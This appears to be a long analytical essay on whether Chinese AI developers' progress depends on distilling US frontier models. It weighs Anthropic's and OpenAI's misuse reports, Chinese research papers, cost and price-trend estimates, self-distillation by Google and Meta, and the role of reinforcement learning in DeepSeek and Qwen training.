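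Anthropic published its largest figures in the same week, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report covers seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, more than 23 million to Moonshot in the same months and over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Adding these counts to the earlier ones could count some exchanges twice, because the June accusation against Alibaba covers some of the same weeks.

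The September report also describes a wider range of methods. Some developers allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and others got Claude to write out reasoning that Anthropic normally hides. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returned its answers as their own and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Every campaign used models that Anthropic offers to the public. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5, a more restricted model, so these rivals were not learning from Anthropic's strongest model.

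The dates don't always fit the claims about which models benefited. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude's capabilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. But the security researcher Noah Lebovic published tests of versions of Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 on 24 April, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (2026). The exchanges that Anthropic counted between May and July therefore can't have helped to train those versions. If Claude did help, it was through earlier exchanges, for which Anthropic gives no total.

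OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot, which Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* on 30 September, has a similar weakness. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* describes a campaign to extract hidden reasoning that began on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw up to 16,000 requests of a particular kind from more than 4,000 users, and it eventually found over 15,000 users with similar prompts. OpenAI isn't sure they all belonged to one group but believes the core had links to Moonshot. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, about two weeks into the campaign and before the busiest days that OpenAI describes. The campaign is therefore better evidence about Moonshot's plans for its next model than about how it made K3.

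### What Chinese documents show

In November 2026, Reuters published evidence that depends much less on the accusers. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Many of the authors had no reason to hide what they were doing, since training one model on another's outputs is common in research and, as Reuters notes, not illegal.

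Three of the papers give examples of this kind of training. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and built 10,750 bilingual examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In a February 2026 paper, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem, and trained a smaller model to make such plans.

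According to Reuters, the practice has since spread from research into industry. Companies have written software to automate it, and specialist workers prepare the material. This is good evidence that Chinese developers use American teachers, the weakest of the three senses of dependence, but much weaker evidence that they need those teachers to catch up. The Shanghai experiment used only thousands of examples. GPT-4 was two years old when Alibaba published its paper, and GPT-4o was well behind the frontier by February 2026. The students in two of the three papers were small models, so it's unclear how much the same techniques contributed to any developer's flagship model.

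A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai researchers worried that too much distillation would discourage original work and leave developers waiting for breakthroughs by the teacher models' makers.

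### From exchanges to training data

An exchange can be a one-line answer or a long programming session, so the counts don't show how much text was obtained without an estimate of length. Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, Moonshot and MiniMax had obtained roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a set ten times as large would be very reasonable. The following table applies his assumption to the figures in Anthropic's February and September reports.

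| Developer and period | Exchanges | Tokens | Multiple of Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, February report | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 6.5–16 |
| Moonshot, February report | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| DeepSeek, February report | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | 0.08–0.19 |
| Alibaba, May–July 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion | 76–189 |
| Moonshot, May–July 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion | 12–29 |
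| DeepSeek, 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million | 121–303 billion | 6–15 |
| Z.ai, 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 1.7–4.3 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 | 4–10 billion | 0.2–0.5 |

The exchanges may be shorter than assumed. In the s1 experiment, Gemini's reasoning traces averaged about 3,600 tokens. At that length, the February exchanges of MiniMax and Moonshot total 59 billion tokens, still about three times Olmo 3's set. The US agencies describe billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Taken literally, that suggests closer to a thousand tokens per exchange, but the phrase is probably too loose to support a calculation.

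On any of these estimates except the last, MiniMax had enough material for a large fine-tuning programme, but on the February figures DeepSeek did not. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were probably the work of a small team and would make a negligible difference to its next model. The July figure is eighty times as high, so that judgement may no longer hold for DeepSeek's later models, though part of the increase may come from better detection.

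Alibaba's total is so large that most of it probably never became training text. Even the low estimate is more than seven times the enlarged set that Lambert considers reasonable. Developers discard much of the data they collect. The s1 team, for example, kept only 1,000 of its 59,029 examples. If Alibaba kept the same proportion, it would have had about 2.6 million exchanges, or 26 to 64 billion tokens. That would be an ordinary fine-tuning set, one to three times the size of Olmo 3's.

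Rivals also used many exchanges for other purposes. Anthropic says Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already extracted. Moonshot used almost 300,000 in one ten-day period to answer its own customers, though it also saved at least some of those exchanges. Such uses can still save money, but nobody can estimate how much by counting each exchange as a new training example for the student model.

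A larger collection of outputs also doesn't necessarily make a better student, as the s1 experiment showed. Lambert notes that researchers have often seen a particular teacher make a student worse, for reasons they didn't expect. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. That finding would make the exchange counts more alarming, but the company doesn't say how large the gains were or describe the student models.

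A rough cost estimate helps explain why the two sides interpret the same figures so differently. If a frontier model's tokens cost $10 per million, Z.ai's exchanges would have cost between $340,000 and $850,000, or $7 million to $18 million if it had continued at the same rate for a year. Epoch AI put Z.ai's spending on research computing at $183 million for the first half of 2025 alone. A supporter of Anthropic's view would say that Z.ai got the benefits of a far larger research budget for very little, while a sceptic would say that a company spending so much on its own research evidently relies on more than Claude. Testing these views would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs and comparing the cost of reaching a given score. Anthropic's reports contain no such comparison.

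### Denials, interests and missing records

China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. The day after the US agencies issued their advisory, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. In private, at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but Reuters found no document in which the government told companies to distil American models.

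The companies have said less. Alibaba didn't immediately respond to Reuters about the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and it hadn't answered the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* in June either. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), relied instead on Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" after climbing it. Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as one of the seven developers. A failure to comment isn't an admission, and a company facing possible sanctions may have good legal reasons to keep quiet.

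The dispute is hard to settle because the companies making the accusations hold the records. Anthropic has published totals, some examples of techniques and a summary of how it identified the companies it accuses. Outsiders can't check its attributions without the underlying requests and account data, which also contain private customer information and clues that would help people avoid detection. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by a US think tank, repeats many of Anthropic's figures but warns that nobody has independently verified them. The joint advisory carries the authority of three government agencies, but readers can't tell how much of their evidence came from the same few companies.

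These companies have a good deal to gain from their accusations, since the firms they accuse compete with them on price. Anthropic has long argued for export controls and presents distillation as a reason to keep them. In its memo to Congress, OpenAI also warned about how fast China was adding electricity capacity. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai expects the accusations to prepare the way for controls and sanctions on models and algorithms. American critics have complained of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalls that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion a few months earlier to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of training on pirated copies of their books.

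None of this makes the counts false. Anthropic can see its own traffic, and inventing 151 million exchanges would be a serious risk for a company that shares its findings with the authorities. Its interest matters more when it makes claims about things it cannot see. It has direct evidence of what the accounts requested, but less of what happened to the answers afterwards, and less still of how well Qwen or Kimi would have performed without them.

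SCSP similarly warns that the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models can't be used to separate the effect of distillation from that of China's own engineering. It estimates the gap from a chart of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and about 9 points by November 2025. Most of the gap had therefore closed before the largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic has counted. Distillation may have been important in 2024 as well, as the US agencies believe, but no one has published comparable counts for that year.

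### Breach of terms and theft

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to develop competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. Anthropic also refuses to sell access to Claude in China. If its attributions are correct, the Chinese developers broke its terms. Some of their suppliers may also have committed fraud, since Anthropic says that resellers open accounts with false identities, stolen cards and stolen access keys.

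This doesn't show that the developers stole Claude. Nobody claims in these cases that a rival copied the model's parameters. Business Today reports that OpenAI itself said Moonshot did not hack its systems, break encryption, read stored chats or breach a database. Whether a company has a property right in its model's answers to a paying customer is a separate legal question. Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three developers when it first accused them. Even Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke conditionally in July, threatening sanctions for distillation campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft".

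Breaches of this kind were also common before the present dispute. According to Lambert, American academics and builders of open models used to worry a lot about violating the same terms. They stopped worrying in 2024, and no provider has taken action against the smaller groups. The legal question has little bearing on the economic one, because a teacher model's answer is equally useful for training a student model whether the student's developer obtained it with a stolen card, under a valid contract or from a public dataset.

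### Students that outperform their supposed teachers

Kratsios assumes in his memorandum that a distilled model is an inferior copy that looks good only on selected tests. Lebovic disputes this with evidence from his work in computer security. He gave several models ten tasks based on security flaws he and his colleagues had discovered, one of which allowed an attacker to take over accounts at a major American bank. To get full marks, a model had to find and exploit the flaw by itself. The flaws weren't public, so a developer could not have trained its model on the answers.

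Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which critics accuse of being a distillation of Claude Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 in the evaluation. So did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which was also supposedly trained on Opus outputs. On some tasks, even a small Qwen model that can run on a laptop when compressed regularly beat Opus 4.6. This improvement was recent, since the previous generation of small Qwen models couldn't complete the evaluation and the large Qwen 3.5 had done far worse than its public benchmark scores suggested.

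Lebovic's test was narrow, with ten tasks in one field, and he doesn't claim that the small model could replace Opus in general. He also found that two newer American models, Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, beat GLM 5.1. But if GLM 5.1 was distilled, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the claim that distilled models are always inferior. If it wasn't distilled, the result undermines the accusation instead. Lambert gives another example. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was at one time better than the larger Opus, in his view largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus.

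A student model that outperforms its teacher must have gained some of its ability from another source, such as better pre-training data or its own reinforcement learning. It may still have gained most of its ability from the teacher, for very little money. Lebovic's result therefore counts against the idea that a rival can't overtake the model it learns from, but it doesn't show how much money the rival saved by learning from that model.

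Kimi K3 has produced the same disagreement on a larger scale. SCSP puts it at 158 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A later Interconnects post argues that a model this good shows distillation can have contributed only a relatively small amount. But a high score could equally be a sign that distillation works well. The Decoder points to the model's weaknesses. A British government institute found it far behind frontier models at cyberattacks, and it was also weak at mathematics. This might suggest that Moonshot had copied some abilities and missed others, but a developer that concentrated its own reinforcement learning on programming could produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but is nowhere near the whole explanation. He points out that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and that, on a preliminary estimate,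 its score lies exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Much of its improvement may therefore have come from making the model bigger, which Moonshot had to pay for itself.

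## The view that cheap models are mostly the leaders' own flagships, compressed

The best-known price falls in AI didn't require anyone to copy a competitor's model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made all seven models in Epoch AI's series of the cheapest models at GPT-3.5's level. Du's longer series shows a 600-fold drop, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small Google model, in February 2025. Flash beat GPT-4, which had cost $30, on most benchmarks. If these companies distilled their cheap models from their own flagships, the price falls still depended on frontier models as teachers.

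In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that distillation from better flagships is the main reason the computing needed to run a model of fixed quality has fallen about threefold a year. In his account, each new flagship is a better teacher than the last, so the small models its maker distils from it also improve and reach levels that used to require a larger model. Byrnes applies this explanation only to running models, and thinks the rates usually quoted for training efficiency are misleading for other reasons. He wrote the post quickly, says he has no experience training language models, and doesn't measure how much distillation contributes.

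Suppose a company trains a 500-billion-parameter flagship every year and distils each one into a 50-billion-parameter model. If the second year's small model matches the first year's flagship, customers get last year's best capability at about a tenth of the running cost. This can happen even if the distillation method stays the same, because the second flagship is a better teacher than the first.

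One objection is that distillation might lower costs only once. If it always made a small model as good as an ordinarily trained model of the same date and three times the size, its first use would cut running costs threefold. After that, costs would fall only as fast as ordinary training improved. For distillation to explain a threefold fall every year, its advantage over ordinary training would have to grow from 3 times in the first year to more than 100 times in the fifth. Better teachers may widen the advantage for a while, but Epoch AI would be surprised if a distilled model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of capabilities.

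### What the developers disclose

Google and Meta have described how they distil some of their own models. The table draws on Google's technical reports *Gemini 1.5* (2024), *Gemini 2.5* (2025), *Gemma 2* (2024) and *Gemma 3* (2025), and on Meta's announcement *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). Gemma is Google's family of small open-weight models.

| Student | Teacher | Method | Gain the developer reports |
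|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Teacher supplies its predictions while the student trains | Similar to the older flagship Gemini 1.0 Ultra on several benchmarks |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and smaller | Larger model, unnamed | Student matches a shortened list of the teacher's token probabilities | Significant improvement, no figure |
| Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters | Larger model, unnamed | Student matches the teacher's token probabilities | Average score of 67.7 instead of 60.3 in a test with a small student |
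| Gemma 3, all sizes | Larger model, unnamed | Student matches the teacher on 256 sampled tokens at each position | Version with 4 billion parameters competitive with Gemma 2's 27 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Behemoth | Student learns from labels and teacher's probabilities, with weights that change during training | Substantial improvement, no figure |

Only the Gemma 2 test isolates the effect of distillation. Google trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens twice, once in the ordinary way and once with a teacher, and compared the two versions' averages on three benchmarks. The result is good evidence that compression works, but the teacher had just 7 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show that the teacher has to be a flagship.

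In the Gemma 3 report, a model with 4 billion parameters did about as well as a model from the previous year with nearly seven times as many. Google had trained the older model without a teacher, so part of the gain came from switching to distillation, which the next generation can't repeat. Google had also changed its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Another experiment in the report supports Byrnes more directly. Google found that a student learned better from a small teacher in short training runs, but better from a large one in long runs. A developer that trains its small models for a long time should therefore benefit from a bigger teacher.

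Maverick and Behemoth are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Maverick uses 17 billion of its 400 billion, and Behemoth uses 288 billion of almost 2 trillion. Meta distilled Behemoth into Maverick during pre-training, which it says spread out the computation needed for the teacher's predictions.

DeepSeek fine-tuned students of several sizes, all Alibaba Qwen2.5 models, on text from its own flagship, R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. According to DeepSeek's results, as reproduced by Epoch AI, R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition, while the students scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. On MATH, an easier test, even the smallest student scored 83.9%, compared with R1's 97.3%. Compression therefore lowers the cost of easy tasks much further than the cost of hard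 ones.

### What outsiders infer

The evidence about OpenAI's and Anthropic's small models is mostly indirect. Anthropic has said that frontier developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but that statement doesn't identify any particular teacher and student. Lambert claims in Interconnects that Anthropic distilled a version of Claude Sonnet from Opus. He gives no source, and he thinks the version was 3.5 but isn't sure.

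Epoch AI estimates the size of OpenAI's mini models from how fast they run. These models perform only slightly worse than the full models on various benchmarks, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in just 56% of head-to-head comparisons. But the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. One would expect this pattern from a compressed flagship, since a smaller network has less room for facts, but also from any small model that its developer had trained carefully on reasoning tasks.

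The prices of 2026's cheaper models also don't show whether they were distilled from their makers' flagships. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the decline at roughly 725-fold. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, performs as well as its flagship Fable 5.1 on much of its work. Each company had a stronger or earlier model that could have served as the teacher, but it could also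 have improved its data and reinforcement learning.

### One flagship, several cheap models

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, as Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses. Extra spending on training can therefore pay for itself if it makes the model cheaper to run. A flagship makes this easier because it can teach several small models.

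Suppose a flagship costs $1 billion to train, a plausible order of magnitude for a leading developer. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, and about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing went to final training runs in 2024. The company distils the flagship into four small models. Each costs $40 million to train, plus $20 million to run the flagship over the small model's training text. Each then processes 1,000 trillion tokens for customers, at a running cost of $0.10 per million tokens. Without a teacher, the company would need a model three times as large for the same quality, and it would cost three times as much to train and run.

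| Who bears the flagship's training cost | Training cost of one small model | Total cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship's customers | $60 million | $0.16 |
| Flagship and four small models, in equal shares | $260 million | $0.36 |
| One small model | $1,060 million | $1.16 |
| Nobody, because there is no flagship | $120 million | $0.42 |

The small models are very cheap if sales of the flagship cover its training cost, and still slightly cheaper than models made without a teacher if all five share that cost. If a single small model had to cover the whole cost, it would be nearly three times as expensive as one made without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the computing required.

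The result depends heavily on the assumption that a distilled model can replace an ordinary model three times its size. If it could replace one only 1.5 times its size, the ordinary model would cost $0.21 per million tokens, and distillation would save money only if the flagship's customers paid most of the training cost. The price of a cheap model therefore depends partly on demand for an expensive one. If fewer customers bought flagships, developers would have to recover more of the cost from small models or train less expensive teachers.

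### Whether distillation explains the threefold fall

The figure that Byrnes wants to explain comes from Gundlach and colleagues. They collected old prices from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. This gives the price of running the whole test, so a model that is cheap per token but writes very long answers doesn't look cheaper than it is. They then fitted the equation

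$$\log(\text{price}_{it}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{logit}(\text{score}_i) + \beta_2 t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where $i$ is the model, $t$ is time in years and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part of the price that the equation doesn't explain. The logit turns a score between 0 and 1 into a number without limits, which suits benchmarks where the last few points are the hardest to gain. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how the price changes with time at a fixed score. A value of −1.67, for example, means that the price falls by a factor of $e^{1.67}$, or about 5.3, each year.

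Their main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. They repeated the calculation for open-weight models and divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of falling hardware costs.

| Sample | Yearly price fall, GPQA Diamond | Yearly price fall, AIME-style mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Best-value models, open and closed | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Best-value open-weight models | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
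| Same models, after hardware adjustment | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All open-weight models, after hardware adjustment | 0.85-fold (a rise) | 1.9-fold |

These estimates are imprecise. The 90% interval for the 3.2-fold fall is 1.5 to 6.8, and the last row shows that the trend depends on selecting the best-value models. The hardware adjustment may also be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues treat hardware costs as falling by 30% a year, but the Epoch AI page they cite is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which would mean dividing the total fall by 1.3. The remaining fall on GPQA Diamond would then be 3.5-fold.

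A larger problem for Byrnes's explanation is that the open-weight sample doesn't include OpenAI's mini models or Google's Flash models. His explanation holds only if the makers of the best open-weight models also distilled large models. Google did so for Gemma, Meta for Maverick and DeepSeek for its R1 student models. But a student trained on a rival's outputs would lower the same price trend, so the threefold figure can't be used to distinguish a company's distillation of its own flagship from the copying that OpenAI and Anthropic complain about.

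The comparison between closed and open models may hide some of the effect that Byrnes describes. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the faster fall among closed models to growing competition, but leading developers might also be better at distillation because they have stronger teachers and full access to those teachers' output probabilities. But the study also found that by November 2025, open-weight models offered much of the best value on GPQA Diamond at low and medium cost, while closed models led mainly at the highest scores. This would be hard to explain if most cheap capability came from the leading closed developers' own small models.

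Prices also fell much faster for strong models than for weak ones, by 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of strong models may use distillation or mixture-of-experts designs more. Distillation could produce this pattern because there is the most room for compression when only a huge model has a capability. But mixture-of-experts designs are a serious alternative explanation. Among open-weight models, they offered much of the best value at medium and high cost, while conventional designs stopped improving at an error rate of about 40%.

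A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller network for longer on ordinary text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that developers can cut running costs about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much computing for training. It lists this method and distillation among the reasons raw prices have fallen faster than threefold a year. But the threefold figure already includes distillation, so Byrnes could be right, but the figure doesn't isolate distillation's share. To estimate that share, a researcher would have to compare distilled and ordinary small models from the same year at the same quality.

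### New small models and the price of a finished task

Price data do show that new small models from leading developers matter a great deal. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval: 10% to 59%). An index that followed the same models from month to month fell by only 7% a year, because developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Most of the decline came when they introduced a better model at a similar price.

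Three months account for 63% of the total decline. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and mini accounted for nearly two thirds of the fall in September 2025, and GPT-4.1 nano and mini for almost all of the fall in May. In February, DeepSeek's R1 contributed 34% and OpenAI's o3-mini 13%. Multiplying each model's share by its month's share of the total suggests that five small OpenAI models produced about a third of the whole decline and R1 about 7%, though Zhu warns that such contributions don't add up exactly. This supports the claim that leaders drive down the price of their own past capabilities. It supports Byrnes less strongly, since the index would have fallen in the same way if OpenAI had trained these models without a teacher.

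The price per token is also a poor guide to the price per completed task. A model priced at $1 per million tokens that uses 2,000 tokens on a task costs $0.002, the same as a small reasoning model priced at $0.40 that uses 5,000. Zhu reported a result for the price per completed task in the August 2026 version but withdrew it in the November version. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. All twelve uncertainty intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with a fall, a rise or no change in that price.

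Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) instead tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, and finds that it has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Zhu's data on completed tasks cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in that study, so they can't be used to test its result. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi* reports that the fall in cost in Epoch AI's data began at 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) and slowed to 32% (under 5-fold a year) after two years. Compression would produce such a slowdown if the first small versions of a flagship brought large savings and later ones reached the limits of small networks. Improvements in serving software could also produce it, because they eventually reach a limit too.

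### Why a refusal to sell outputs wouldn't stop it

A developer that refused to sell its flagship's outputs could still use them to train its own small models. Lambert writes in Interconnects that leading developers already have internal-only models for generating synthetic data. The teacher doesn't have to be finished, since Meta released Maverick while its teacher, Behemoth, was still in training. The developer would also have its flagship's full output probabilities, which API customers usually don't get.

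Restrictions on rivals would therefore have little effect on what it costs the leaders to make cheap models, as long as they kept building flagships and wanted to sell smaller versions. Customers might still pay more, because a developer with fewer competitors could keep the savings as profit. Under the competition of August 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. Open-weight models might also improve more slowly, because their developers would have to rely on teachers they owned or could download.

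## The view that rivals' own reinforcement learning and research do most of the work

A developer without access to a stronger model's answers could still improve its own model through reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. Nathan Lambert thinks this now matters more than distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. In Interconnects, he calls text from stronger models arguably the most useful everyday tool an AI researcher has, and grants that it can bring very large gains to a developer with no training pipeline of its own. But he doubts that it is crucial to what Chinese developers achieve after pre-training. The best models need large-scale reinforcement learning, which a rival can't buy through an API, so he had expected the argument over distillation to die down.

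On this view, a teacher's outputs are only a starting point. Thousands of worked solutions give the model a format for long reasoning and raise its success rate on hard problems above zero. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then produces the large gains. The difficult part is building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, checkers that rarely make mistakes, and software that keeps thousands of chips busy, and a developer has to do most of that itself.

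### Why another model can't supply the attempts

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the algorithm behind DeepSeek's reasoning models, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 attempts at a question, and a program gives each one a reward, here simplified to 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than the rest of its group:

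$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts, and $A_i$ is the attempt's advantage. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A starting set helps by making this case less common.

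Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the following quantity:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\Bigr], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $o_i$ at question $q$ under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, divided by its probability under the version that generated it, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The clip limits how far one update can move the model, and the last term keeps the model close to a reference copy.

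The two versions are normally almost the same. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 updates, so the ratio only had to correct for small changes. If Claude had written the attempts, the denominator would have to be Claude's probability for the text, which a customer who receives only text doesn't have. Even with that probability, the ratio would be of little use. If the student gave each token 99% of the probability that Claude gave it, the ratio would fall to about 0.00004 over 1,000 tokens, and the attempt would have almost no effect on training. A developer can fine-tune its model on Claude's correct attempts instead, but that is distillation, and it gives the student no practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

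According to Lambert, most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts. DeepSeek's main run had 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. A rival needs enough chips to run its own model that many times. Lambert takes Chinese developers' published research as evidence that they are excellent at this despite their shortage of chips.

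Epoch AI agrees that companies that distil will probably still have to build their own tasks and do reinforcement learning themselves. But the argument so far shows only that rivals can't buy this training, not that they need it. A student model might reach the same ability by imitating a teacher's finished solutions, and DeepSeek tried both methods.

### R1-Zero and the price of a starting set

DeepSeek began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token. Guo and colleagues made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to this model, without worked solutions from people or other models. They supplied questions, a simple template that put reasoning before the answer, and rules for checking the result. During training, R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, compared with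 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero wasn't a good product. It mixed English and Chinese in the same answer and scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. To make R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek collected thousands of R1-Zero's correct solutions and used human annotators and its own chat model, DeepSeek-V3, to make them more readable. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on the edited solutions before doing more reinforcement learning. R1 scored 83.3% on the same test.

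Alibaba used a similar method for its largest Qwen3 model. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the starting set came from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, and reinforcement learning then used only 3,995 problems and 170 updates. The table shows what each step added.

| Training step | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning on the base model | 15.6% | 77.9% |
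| R1: fine-tuning the same base model on R1-Zero's edited solutions | 15.6% | 59.0% |
| R1: first round of reinforcement learning | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Largest Qwen3 model: reinforcement learning after the starting set | 70.1% | 85.1% |

Reinforcement learning added 62 points when it came first and 15 points when it followed training on a starting set of solutions, so whether it produces the large gains depends on the order of the steps. Training on a few thousand solutions raised R1's score more than the round of reinforcement learning that followed, but those solutions existed only because of the earlier reinforcement learning on R1-Zero.

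DeepSeek reported enough detail to estimate how much another company's teacher would have saved it. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, or $202,000 at $2 an hour. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours and R1 itself 41,000, for a total of $294,000. If DeepSeek had bought suitable reasoning traces elsewhere, it could have skipped the R1-Zero run, which was about two thirds of that total and lasted a little over eight days. That saving would have equaled less than 3% of the cost of pre-training V3-Base, which used 14.8 trillion tokens and would cost about $7 million under the chip assumptions used earlier. None of these figures includes staff, failed runs or the preliminary experiments on a smaller model, and a teacher might have saved some of those costs too.

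This is strong evidence for Lambert's view in mathematics, where a program can check an answer instantly, but weaker evidence in other fields. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each test took too long, and R1 improved little on V3 in that field. They also found no reliable automatic reward for writing. The exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax and Moonshot mostly concerned programming and the use of software tools, where reinforcement learning is harder to do cheaply than in competition mathematics. Lambert himself says Claude has become a more valuable teacher of such work, though he expected its lead to shrink within months.

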